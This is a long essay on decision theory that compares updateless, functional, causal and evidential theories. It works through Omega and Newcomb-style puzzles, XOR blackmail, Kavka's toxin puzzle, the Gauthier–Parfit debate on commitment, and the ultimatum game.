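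Calculating from the prior avoids this. The digit has a one in ten chance of being zero, so the billion adds the same $100 million to the expected value of every policy. Leaving the $1,000 when the million is visible, and taking it when box B is empty, is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 from the boxes. Always taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. A UDT agent that sees the million leaves the $1,000, because its policy affects what is in box B but not the digit.

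Yudkowsky wanted TDT to give the same answer. He proposed a fix to Drescher in which the contents of the box depend on both the decision and the digit. An agent that imagines deciding differently then also imagines different contents, but the same digit. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc. Drescher doubted that it could work, because it treats mathematical facts learned by observation differently from those learned by calculation, and an answer read off a computer screen seems to be both. On Armstrong's puzzle, Yudkowsky said he would take the money. He reasoned that if he were someone who refused, Omega would have told him something else and the digit would have been the same, though he could not say how to compute this formally.

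### The reader who held out for the million

Several readers first answered that they would refuse. One of them argued to Nesov and others that Omega is always right, so refusing is "my only chance at the £1000000". They replied that someone who takes the £10 gets the million half the time. The reader answered that such a person never gets it when Omega appears, and that Omega has appeared in this case. On this view, accepting the £10 repeats the mistake of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

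The coin toss determines whether the envelope is empty before anyone accepts the note, and the envelope is empty just as often for people who would refuse. The reader is right that anyone who accepts will find an empty envelope, but accepting doesn't cause it to be empty. A refuser with an empty envelope gets no visit and therefore no £10.

The reader also argued that takers who have worked everything out in advance may be right to accept, but that someone meeting the problem for the first time is not yet a taker or a refuser. On this argument, that person should refuse, because they can see that refusing guarantees a full envelope. Another commenter replied that anyone who would refuse after thinking it over is already a refuser, whether or not they know it, and that Omega does know. The reader also suggested that an agent who tossed a coin to decide would do better than a taker. But if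 Omega can predict the toss, that agent expects £500,002.50, halfway between the expected payoffs of the two policies.

Some refusers changed their minds. One was persuaded by the remark that it is better for Omega to turn up when you will take its money, and then noticed that the proportion of possible worlds with a full envelope is the same whatever Omega predicts. Another accepted the calculation but found it ironic that a visit from Omega is bad luck for a taker and good luck for a refuser.

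The exchange also bears on Schwarz's argument that we should compare decision theories by how well their followers do once they are in a given situation. If the situation is "Omega is offering £10", refusers do far better than takers, yet CDT recommends taking the money. A causal theorist has to say that the two groups are in different situations because they hold different envelopes. That is a good answer, but it means that comparing how well takers and refusers do doesn't settle whether someone who gets the offer should accept it.

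### XOR blackmail

Mistaking a better sign for a better outcome costs only £5 on average in Armstrong's puzzle, but it can cost far more. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, now usually called XOR blackmail, an AI system that trades stocks faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it will not. The message explains all this. Under EDT the system pays when it gets the message, because paying implies that there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while refusing implies that there is one and it loses $150 million. But a policy of paying costs 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average, whereas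 a policy of refusing costs 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000. Under CDT and UDT the system refuses.

In later versions, the scandal becomes a termite infestation that would cost a homeowner $1,000,000, and the demand is for $1,000. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) point out that people willing to pay have termites as often as anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares add that followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, but for different reasons. If a follower of CDT with termites is asked what would have happened had she paid, she says the same letter would have come and the perfect predictor would have been wrong. A follower of FDT in the same position says no letter would have come. Both say they would still have had termites.

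In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the sender didn't put the termites there and someone who refuses to pay gets a free warning about them. The case does differ from the computer virus threat, where refusing prevents the attack itself. In XOR blackmail, refusing prevents only the message that would have come when there was no scandal.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they prefer a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a coin to decide whether to free him or torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red nine times in ten if he faces torture and one time in ten if he doesn't. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too, and then his captors erase his memory. John knows that he will make the same choice at every red light. If he never pays, a red light means a 90% chance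 of torture. If he always pays, the chance is lower, because the light may be red only because he rigged it. Under EDT he pays, although paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how people should update when they don't know which round they are in.

### When refusing does fill the envelope

A small change to Armstrong's puzzle makes refusing correct. Suppose there is no coin and Omega visits everyone. It puts £1,000,000 in the envelope if it predicts a refusal and leaves it empty otherwise. Omega can now truthfully make the same statement to every agent it meets, but a refuser gets the £1,000,000 and a taker gets £10. This is Newcomb's problem with £10 in the transparent box, and refusing is the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.0005% of the time. A UDT agent, which took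 the £10 in the original puzzle, now refuses. A CDT agent still takes the £10 because its choice can't affect what is in the envelope. An EDT agent refuses in both versions because refusing is equally good evidence that the envelope is full.

Refusing would gain nothing even if Omega's visit were certain. If Alpha's coin still determines whether the envelope is filled, and Omega always comes and makes whichever statement is true, an agent who takes the £10 gets it however the coin lands and expects £500,010. A refuser still expects £500,000. Under UDT, an agent refuses a payoff only if refusing increases what it receives in at least one possible world by enough, weighted by the prior, to make up for its losses in the others. The clerk's policy of refusing raised the payoff from $1 to $5 wherever the briber was responsive, but in Armstrong's original puzzle refusing doesn't raise the payoff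 in either world.

Some of the disagreement in the comments on *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* came from different assumptions about what happens when Omega stays away. One reader wrote the puzzle as a short computer program and concluded that the agent should obviously refuse. The program labelled the cases in which Omega could not speak truthfully a "contradiction" and gave no payoff for them. Another reader replied that it had to be part of a larger program that gave those cases a payoff. If the agent keeps Alpha's envelope in those cases, as Armstrong specified, taking the note is worth £5 more than refusing. If the agent gets nothing unless Omega appears, refusing is worth £500,000 and taking is worth £5.

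Omega says the same words in every version, so the agent can't tell from them which version it faces, and the sums are so unequal that a tiny doubt matters. Suppose the agent assigns prior probability s to the version in which Omega fills the envelope, and the rest to Armstrong's. Refusing gains £999,990 in the first and loses £5 on average in the second, so it is the better policy if s is more than about one in 200,000. One reader, about 95% sure of having understood the puzzle, said they would refuse the £10 for this kind of reason. Armstrong, who had chosen the ratio deliberately, replied that Omega would snatch back the note and return with a cheque for £100,000, which the reader said they would take. With the larger sum the threshold rises to about 5.3%, so a 5% doubt is just small enough to make taking the cheque the better policy.

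## Does a commitment to refuse still bind once the offer has come? Gauthier, Parfit and the toxin puzzle

The clerk and the agent with the transparent boxes had a reason to commit in advance to refusing a payoff, whereas nobody had a reason to commit to refusing Armstrong's £10. Their difficulty came later, when refusing could only cost them money. Philosophers were arguing about this difficulty well before TDT and UDT existed, mostly in cases about intentions, promises and threats.

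### A million dollars for an intention

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and if it finds one, the billionaire pays in the morning. The person is then free not to drink the toxin.

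Kavka thought that a rational person could not get this money. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy, 2009) sets out the reasoning. By the afternoon the money will either have arrived or not, so drinking the toxin will only hurt. The person can see this tonight. If nobody can intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do, then the person cannot form the intention to drink and doesn't get paid.

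The most popular response to the toxin puzzle is to find a reason for drinking. On this view, if it is rational to intend an act in certain circumstances, and those circumstances come about as expected, then the act is rational too. That reverses the usual order, in which people have reason to intend something because they have reason to do it. Levy objects that the billionaire pays for the intention alone, so the $1,000,000 cannot also justify the drinking. Calling the intention a promise to oneself doesn't help, because that promise was meant to serve the person's own interests, and by the afternoon drinking would affect those interests only by causing a day of pain.

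David Gauthier compared whole courses of action. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it brings $1,000,000 and a day of illness, while doing neither brings nothing. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, but nobody can plan to do that if intending to drink requires believing that one will. Levy thinks the comparison shows only that the intention is rational, and that acting on it could still be irrational.

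UDT's recommendation depends on what the scanner detects. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. If an agent can sincerely intend to drink at midnight and drop the intention after breakfast, that is its best policy, because it is worth $1,000,000 and drinking is worth $990,000. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, contrasts this with a version in which the billionaire pays for a *prediction* that the agent will drink. If the prediction is right with probability p, and the agent would drink only after being paid, drinking is worth 990,000p dollars and not drinking is worth 1,000,000(1 − p). Drinking is the better policy when p is above about 50.3%.

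Greene argues that only the second version is a problem for someone who always picks the best act available at the time. In Kavka's own version, such a person has every reason to form the intention before midnight and to drop it afterwards. A machine that forces the agent to drink also works only in the second version because, as the philosopher Edward McClennen pointed out, someone who knows that a machine will pour the toxin down their throat needn't intend to drink it.

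The two versions are nearly equivalent for an agent that knows itself well. If it can intend to drink only when it expects to drink, and its expectations about itself are accurate, then a brain scan that detects the intention also correctly predicts that it will drink, so a UDT agent of this kind drinks the toxin.

### Gauthier's argument from dispositions

Beyond solving the puzzle, Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep one's agreements even when breaking them would leave one better off. He adapted an example from David Hume, in which one farmer's crops will ripen next week and a neighbour's in two weeks. Each does better if they harvest together. But once the neighbour has helped with the first harvest, the first farmer gains nothing by helping with the second. A neighbour who can tell that the farmer thinks this way won't help at all.

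So it is better for the farmer to be disposed to return the help, as long as people can't reliably hide what they are like. Gauthier concluded that returning it is rational. In his theory, an agent should choose the dispositions that benefit it most, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. On the standard view, an act is rational only if the act itself is expected to be best.

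Greene points out that the neighbour's choice depends on predicting what the farmer will do, not on the farmer's disposition. If the neighbour sees that the farmer is disposed to help but expects the farmer to have a change of heart, the neighbour will stay at home. If the help is worth $1,000,000 and returning it costs $1,000, the farmer faces the transparent Newcomb problem, with a crop in place of the boxes.

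### The bomb and the coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit agrees that such dispositions can benefit those who have them and that it can be rational to acquire them. But he denies that it is then rational to act on them.

In his main example, two people live on a desert island and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and always carries out threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut.

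Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. This implies that the victim should die rather than hand over the coconut, and for a time Gauthier accepted that. He later added that we must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better, which seems to let the victim give in. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition once saved the victim's life. Acquiring it was therefore a benefit overall, so the revised principle again implies that the victim should die. Parfit also adds that a rescue party has just landed, so a victim who hands over the coconut will soon be free.

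Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be a benefit at the moment of acting. This saves the victim, but it undermines his defence of keeping promises. Someone who could break a promise quickly and in secret would be better off without the disposition to keep it, at least for those few minutes, and so could rationally break it.

A UDT agent's choice on the island depends on the chance of a lapse and the value of each outcome. Say that freedom is worth 100, slavery 20, death 0 and a coconut 1. If someone who ignores all threats has a 5% chance of dying because of a lapse, ignoring them is worth 95 and giving in is worth 20. A UDT agent therefore ignores all threats, including the one that kills it. Its prior already allowed for a lapse, so the lapse is no reason to abandon the policy. In this respect UDT is closest to the principle that Gauthier gave up.

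But a policy in UDT specifies a response to every possible observation, so it can include exceptions. The agent could ignore all threats unless rescuers are on the beach and the demand is for a single coconut. The agent would lose at most one coconut by making this exception, which is worthwhile if the chance of a lapse on the day of the rescue is more than 1%. A UDT agent might therefore survive the version that is hardest for Gauthier. (An exception for every small demand would be a mistake, because the bomber could ask for a coconut every hour.) Gauthier said that any exception might make the disposition less valuable beforehand, and Parfit lets him assume so. If an exception would reduce its value by enough, the UDT agent dies too.

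### Acts that nobody was predicting

In Parfit's other example, which he calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber will soon leave. In the meantime the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

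Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is mad. So Parfit adds that the robber saw him take the drug and needs no convincing. The acts now only do harm, but Gauthier's theory still counts them as rational because they result from the best disposition to have. This is a serious objection to Gauthier, but it doesn't carry over to UDT. The robber responds to the drug and not to whether the man burns his manuscripts, so if the man still has any choice, taking the drug and sparing the manuscripts is a better policy than taking it and burning them. On the island, by contrast, the bomber responds to whether the victim would refuse.

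This difference also matters for nuclear deterrence, which Gauthier and David Lewis argued about in the 1980s. They agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, since the intention might prevent an attack. Gauthier inferred that retaliating would be rational if deterrence failed, because nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis rejected this inference, and Parfit sides with him, arguing that the policy requires only the intention and that any harmful acts that follow are unwelcome side effects.

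He is right if the enemy can detect only intentions. But only a state that really would retaliate can deter an enemy who reliably predicts acts, and then the intention and the act are much harder to separate. Even so, Parfit asks in reply why someone should remain faithful to a threat that has already failed. A defender of UDT can only appeal to the prior again, so the two sides are in the same position as in the clerk's case.

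Gauthier also argued that the standard self-interest theory tells us to believe his theory instead, because we would be better off believing it. Parfit answers with an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, we have no reason to follow its advice about what to believe. Being rewarded for believing a theory also doesn't make it true, since a demon might reward people for believing that only someone called Bertie, in a pink bow tie, can act rationally.

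The same objection applies to anyone who defends UDT only by pointing out how much money its followers make. Greene supplies the missing premise that a theory of practical rationality should reliably bring success to people who follow it, given what they believe. Anyone who accepts this premise has a good reason to count the clerk's refusal as rational. Parfit would not accept it, since he thinks that irrational beliefs and irrational acts can both sometimes be beneficial, and that a good theory should admit this.

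Followers of CDT often say something similar about Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene shows that this isn't quite right. A follower of CDT who would feel terrible about cheating the driver in the desert pays for ordinary reasons, and the driver rescues that person too, because the driver rewards paying, whatever the reason.

### Resolutions and binding

McClennen suggested that a rational agent can be resolute. A resolute agent resolves to follow the plan it sees is best, and later follows it even if some other act then looks better. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, notes that if rational agents can do this, using devices that penalize or remove the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout. A resolute clerk who has decided to refuse small bribes wouldn't need to leave $10 with a colleague.

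The weakness, as Greene explains, is that the agent must actually have made the resolution. A clerk who had never thought about bribery before being offered the first dollar has made no resolution, and takes the money. Bribers who can foresee this will bring $1. In a footnote, McClennen left open that it might be enough for the agent to be someone who *would* have resolved to refuse, but he didn't develop the idea.

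In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne instead kept the standard theory and blamed its bad results on the agent's inability to bind itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes one of their examples. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first twenty, she would get almost 1 and stay in Eden.

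Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations, and that lacking this ability isn't a deficiency. Schwarz, though, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reads them as holding that an ideally rational agent needs the ability, and he has some sympathy with that view. Meacham thinks we should reject the underlying principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Greene gives a good reason to reject it. A follower of CDT with enough charm could talk the driver into a rescue whatever the driver had predicted, but nobody would conclude that the driver leaves people in the desert because they lack charm.

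"Binding" can also mean two things. Meacham distinguishes having an extra option, which takes the agent straight to a plan's outcome, from having the willpower to carry the plan out. Arntzenius and his co-authors need binding to mean the extra option. Willpower wouldn't help an agent that always follows the standard theory, because carrying out a plan that violates the theory would mean no longer following it. According to Schwarz, an agent that has bound itself to take one box makes no decision when the boxes arrive, but blindly executes the plan. On this account, the clerk can rationally arrange in advance to refuse the dollar, and the arrangement can succeed, but the clerk cannot rationally *decide* to refuse once the dollar is on the desk.

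Schwarz also doubts that people should bind themselves in advance to take one box. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone sensibly takes both boxes here, but people disposed to take one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, the disposition to take one box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it is worth having only if the original is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. UDT includes both possibilities in the prior and gives the same answer. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people reward trustworthiness all the time and that demons like this one are rare. That seems right, but it is an empirical claim that no decision theory can establish.

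### An agent with no need to commit

A UDT agent does not need to have made an earlier resolution. As Demski and colleagues put it informally, the agent does what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered the situation in advance. A UDT clerk who has never thought about bribes still refuses the first dollar, if enough of the bribers in its prior respond to its policy.

A UDT agent also acts differently from an agent that makes a real commitment at the wrong time. Greene describes a version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors, each right 90% of the time. The first pays $1,000,000,000 if she predicts that the agent will *accept* a later offer of $1,000. The second, predicting afterwards, pays $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent will refuse it. Accepting is worth $900,101,000 on average and refusing is worth $100,900,000. An agent that hears about the game between the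 two predictions and considers only what it can still cause would bind itself to refuse. A UDT agent accepts, and so does an agent that follows Greene's own theory, because that theory evaluates plans from "the beginning", before any prediction.

Greene prefers this to a theory Meacham formulated, which is very close to UDT and ranks policies by an agent's initial beliefs. Greene worries that an agent without any of its evidence wouldn't know whether the prediction had already happened. If it thought it was very probably too late to affect the prediction, it would keep the money. The objection works if adopting a policy is an event at some unknown date that affects only what comes later. It doesn't work against the version of UDT used here, which ranks a policy by how a whole world goes if the agent has that policy, including any earlier prediction of it.

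In 2025, Demski and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses whole policies (UDT1.1) never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming its expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Self-modification here means an action that changes the agent's own response to some other observation. For each policy containing such actions, they construct another that looks the same from outside but involves no self-modification, so the two have equal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a CDT agent can strictly prefer to modify itself.

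The assumption is demanding in the clerk's case. If bribers can see that the clerk has left $10 with a colleague but cannot see what the clerk would do without that deposit, the deposit is worth making even under UDT. But Newcomb's Revenge satisfies the assumption, because the demon responds to the agent's policy for another situation, so calling that problem unfair requires a narrower idea of fairness.

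Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the first theorem because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust its later self. They prove two more results for Dai's earlier version of UDT, which is more realistic because it chooses one response at a time. One assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. The other lets the agent be unsure what it will do later, but requires it to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is.

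These results show that the agent approves of its own refusals when it judges them by the prior that produced them. Parfit never denied that someone could consistently do this, so none of the results answers his objection.

A more practical worry is that the prior may be bad. Demski and colleagues say that an agent with limited time to think can start with almost arbitrary beliefs, and that acting on commitments based on them is questionable. UDT does allow some learning. In their variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 on heads and, on tails, pays $100 to an agent that would have paid. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega asks what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should pay only if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses, its estimate is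 11/12, so it keeps its money. But if Omega pays according to how often the agent would pay the $10 across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay.

The agent should therefore act on what it has learned to the extent that the predictor takes the same information into account. The victim on the island should ask whether the bomber's earlier behaviour depended on what the victim would do once rescuers were on the beach. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get similarly sensible behaviour when the agent learns something by thinking longer instead of by observing.

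### Can anyone refuse utility?

A simpler objection is that this debate rests on a confusion. If the clerk refuses the dollar, the clerk must prefer refusing it, so refusing has the higher utility. On this view, people can turn down money but not utility. As Andreou puts the dilemma, commitment seems redundant if we prefer the option we commit to and irrational if we don't.

Under one interpretation of UDT, the objection is fully correct. The agent is a deontologist, who cares about whether an act is right and not about its consequences. The right act is whichever one the expected utility formula ranks highest. In counterfactual mugging, this agent gives up its $100 but loses no utility, because it only wanted to act rightly. If Omega asked it to give up utility instead of dollars, it couldn't comply, because whatever it chose would have the highest utility.

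This interpretation doesn't change the agent's behavior, and it may help people imagine what a UDT agent could be thinking. But the probabilities in the formula become fixed numbers in a rule and no longer express what the agent believes. The interpretation also makes it impossible to say what the clerk loses by refusing, though the clerk plainly gives up a dollar's worth of utility in this world for a policy that yields more on average.

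The objection is correct if "utility" means whatever an agent's choices maximize. Andreou instead uses "preference" for a comparison the agent makes between options, which its choices may or may not reveal. Someone can follow through on a plan while thinking another option would now be better. In this sense, the clerk can prefer having the dollar and still refuse it. Andreou also points out that people can get some benefits of cooperation and self-control only if they can commit to an option other than the one they prefer, so commitment isn't redundant.

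### Who gets the word "rational"?

Schmied would reserve the word "rational" for the standard theory. He calls UDT and its relatives "commitment theory" and has readers make a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational. He compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even though you don't feel like it in the morning.

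This is close to Parfit's position, with the added advice to acquire the disposition. It gives nearly the same practical recommendations as FDT without requiring anyone to believe that burning to death in Bomb is rational. But people have to make the commitment at a particular time, so in principle they could still lose out to a predictor who studied them before they made it. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has predicted them closely enough to detect the difference.

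Wei Dai objected that the meaning of "rational" matters more than making the recommendations easier to accept. He sees no sense in conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Finding such an account is one of the main aims of the theories that Schmied wants to rename. Schmied himself writes in his notes that he thinks his proposal ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside, and that the people who call these refusals rational are closer to the truth.

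## A one-dollar offer from a ten-dollar sum: the ultimatum game

In economics, the problem of threats that nobody wants to carry out arises in the ultimatum game. An experimenter puts up $10 for two strangers to divide. One of them, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a whole number of dollars. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and cannot haggle. Like the clerk, the responder can only say yes or no, but a refusal here also costs the proposer a definite sum.

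Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares the game to selling a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value. If the buyer refuses to go above $5,300, the seller must accept a tenth of that value or lose the sale. A responder offered $1 out of $10 faces the same choice.

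### Backward induction and empty threats

The standard solution starts from the last move. A responder offered $1 accepts because a dollar is better than nothing, and would accept any larger offer too. The proposer foresees this, offers $1 and keeps $9. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an economics textbook chapter, describes the result as efficient, since the players receive the full $10 between them, but unfair.

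This method is called backward induction, and *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) presents it as an algorithm. The algorithm takes a decision that ends the game whatever the player does, marks the move that gives that player the most, and replaces the decision with the outcome of that move. It repeats this until only the start of the game is left. In the ultimatum game, it first determines the responder's answer to each possible offer, then the proposer's choice among offers. The responder gets nothing from an offer of $0 whether they accept or refuse, so the algorithm can mark either answer and has two solutions. In one, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts, and in the other, the proposer offers $1 to a responder who would refuse only $0.

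The game has many more Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. For example, suppose the proposer offers $5 and the responder would refuse anything less. The proposer would get nothing by offering less and would keep less than $5 by offering more, while the responder can't get more than the $5 offered. Apt and Simon show that every possible division of the money can be made an equilibrium in the same way. There is even an equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing, the responder would refuse every offer, and both get nothing.

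The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, subgame perfection, to remove equilibria like these. A subgame is what remains of a game from some decision onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. When the proposer offers $5, the responder never has to answer an offer of $1, so the Nash test doesn't check whether refusing it would be in the responder's interest. Subgame perfection does check, and refusing would leave the responder a dollar worse off than accepting. Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat. Only the two solutions from backward induction pass the test.

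*Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) states the postulate behind this, that it is not rational to threaten a refusal if it is not rational to carry it out. Gauthier relied on much the same link between threatening and refusing to argue that refusing can be rational, since threatening to refuse can be. Parfit and Lewis rejected the link.

There is also a simple argument, which doesn't involve threats, for accepting every offer. For any fixed offer, accepting gives the responder at least as much as refusing, and more if the offer is above zero, so a policy of accepting everything does at least as well as any other. The argument is sound under UDT when the offer really is fixed. But a proposer who works out the responder's policy before choosing an offer will make different offers to responders with different policies, so it is a mistake to compare those policies while holding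 the offer fixed.

### Who gets the nine dollars

Yudkowsky works out what happens when followers of different decision theories play each other. He assumes that the players have common knowledge of each other's decision procedures and can predict each other by simulation, proof or abstract reasoning.

| Proposer | Responder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | CDT or EDT | Offers $1, responder accepts |
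| LDT | CDT or EDT | Offers $1, responder accepts |
| CDT or EDT | Updateless LDT | Offers $9, responder accepts |
| LDT | Updateless LDT | No derived solution |

CDT and EDT responders accept $1 for the same reasons that the clerk took the bribe under those theories. An LDT proposer is no more generous than a CDT proposer, so it offers them only $1. One version of the LDT proposer searches for proofs, starting with the best result it could hope for. It first looks for an offer that provably leaves it with $10 and finds none, since a responder has no reason to accept $0. It then looks for an offer that provably leaves it with $9 and finds that offering $1 works.

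An updateless responder can run the same kind of search over its own policies. It first looks for a policy that provably earns it $10. The obvious candidate is to refuse anything less than $10, but then the proposer gets nothing whatever it offers, so it might offer any amount, and there is no proof that it will offer $10. The responder then looks for a policy that provably earns $9 and tries refusing anything less than $9. A CDT proposer that simulates this responder finds that it would get nothing by offering $1 to $8 and $1 by offering $9, so it offers $9. The responder can prove this in advance, so it adopts the policy.

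The proposer gives in for the same reason that a CDT responder accepts $1, which is that someone else's behaviour has left it with a choice between a dollar and nothing. If the proposer's prediction is correct, the responder never has to refuse anything. The responder gives up money only if a low offer comes from a proposer that has made a mistake or would have offered $1 to anyone. If only some proposers can predict the responder, the clerk's calculation applies with $9 in place of $5, so refusing is the better policy if more than one proposer in nine is responsive.

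### Two players who would both hold out

The responder gets $9 because the proposer treats the responder's policy as fixed and makes the offer that maximizes its own payoff. An updateless proposer could also choose a policy of its own, such as offering $1 no matter whom it faces. Each cell below gives the proposer's payoff, then the responder's.

| | Responder accepts anything | Responder refuses below $9 |
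|---|---|---|
| Proposer always offers $1 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |
| Proposer offers the least the responder will accept | $9, $1 | $1, $9 |

If the proposer always offers $1, the responder's best policy is to accept anything. If the responder refuses less than $9, the proposer's best policy is to offer $9. Both pairs of policies are stable, and each player prefers the one in which its own demand comes first and the other adapts, but if both stick to their demands, neither gets anything.

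Nothing in the set-up determines whose demand takes priority. Yudkowsky calls the situation "precommitment warfare" and imagines two agents that can rewrite their own code. Suppose the responder immediately rewrites itself to accept only $9. If the proposer would then offer $9, the responder has every reason to rewrite itself this way, so the proposer should not be an agent that gives in. The same reasoning applies to a responder facing a proposer that has rewritten itself to offer only $1. Moving first doesn't help, because an updateless agent can decide not to reward the other for it.

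UDT's formula doesn't resolve this. To score a policy, the agent needs to know what would happen if it had that policy. The clerk's problem specified how each briber would respond, but here the other player calculates a response that depends on the first player's policy. To prove that demanding $9 will earn $9, the responder has to prove that the proposer will give in, while the proposer is looking for a proof that the responder will give in. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a formal solution in any plausible system. He informally suggested that the responder should accept what it considers a fair share and refuse lower offers only some of the time.

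### Halberstadt's even split

In the LessWrong post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, Halberstadt argues that two such players can settle on an equal division without communicating. In his version, Adam has $100 to divide with Becky. Under CDT, he offers her one cent and she takes it. She would do better to bind herself beforehand, for instance by promising a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99. Adam could prevent this by binding himself first. If they follow CDT, announcing a commitment isn't enough. Becky could say that she will throw away all her money if she accepts a cent, but once she has the cent, she will have no reason to do it.

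Halberstadt sums up updateless decision theory as acting as if, on the day you were born, you had made the best precommitments for every possible situation. These have to cover both Adam's position and Becky's. The other player has probably made much the same commitments as you, so if you commit to offering a cent as Adam and refusing anything below $99.99 as Becky, you would get nothing in either role. If you both instead commit to offering $50 as Adam and refusing less than $50 as Becky, you get $50 in either role.

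This is a good argument against demanding more as a responder than you would offer as a proposer. It is less good as an argument for an even split. Go back to the $10 game and suppose that an agent plays a copy of itself, with a coin toss to decide who proposes. Its policy is to offer x dollars and to refuse anything below y. If x is less than y, the copies refuse each other's offers and get nothing. Otherwise the agent's expected payoff is:

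½ × (10 − x) + ½ × x = 5

The x cancels out, so copies that offer $1 and accept $1 average $5 each, the same as copies that always split the money evenly.

The argument works if each extra dollar is worth less to a player than the one before, as Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) assume in *Social preferences or moral concerns*. They study an ultimatum game in which people choose an offer and a minimum acceptable offer before they know which role they will have. These people care partly about how they would do against someone with the same strategy. If the sum is w and v(m) is the value of m dollars to the player, this part of their utility is v(w − x) + v(x) when the offer x is at least the minimum, and zero otherwise. With the assumption about extra dollars, the even split is the best policy. If v is the square root, for example, offering $1 out of $10 scores √9 + √1 = 4, while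 offering $5 scores √5 + √5, or about 4.47. So Halberstadt's conclusion holds for players who would rather have $5 for certain than toss a coin for $9 or $1, but not for players whose utility is the number of dollars they get.

Even then, the argument supports making fair offers but not refusing low ones. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that a player who cares only about doing well against a copy will offer half but can set any minimum from zero up to half, because the copy offers half anyway. In their model, players who also care about their actual payoffs refuse positive offers only out of spite, which here means disliking having less than the other player. This is because the model takes the offers a player expects as given, so refusing a low offer can't raise them. The case for refusing has to come from proposers who are not copies, who would offer less if the player would accept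 it, and who can tell that the player won't.

A commenter on Halberstadt's post pointed out that the outcome depends on who the other player is. If Adam is a "5%-Bot" that offers 5% without any thought, Becky should accept, even if she decides updatelessly. If one algorithm controls both players, it will choose whichever division its utility function ranks highest, such as 80/20 in Becky's favour. That algorithm needn't be updateless, because a causal one could have Becky accept everything and have Adam make the offer it ranks highest. The commenter added that the difficulty remains if the players reason separately, because they still need a joint utility function to aim at, and the argument includes no account of where that function comes from.

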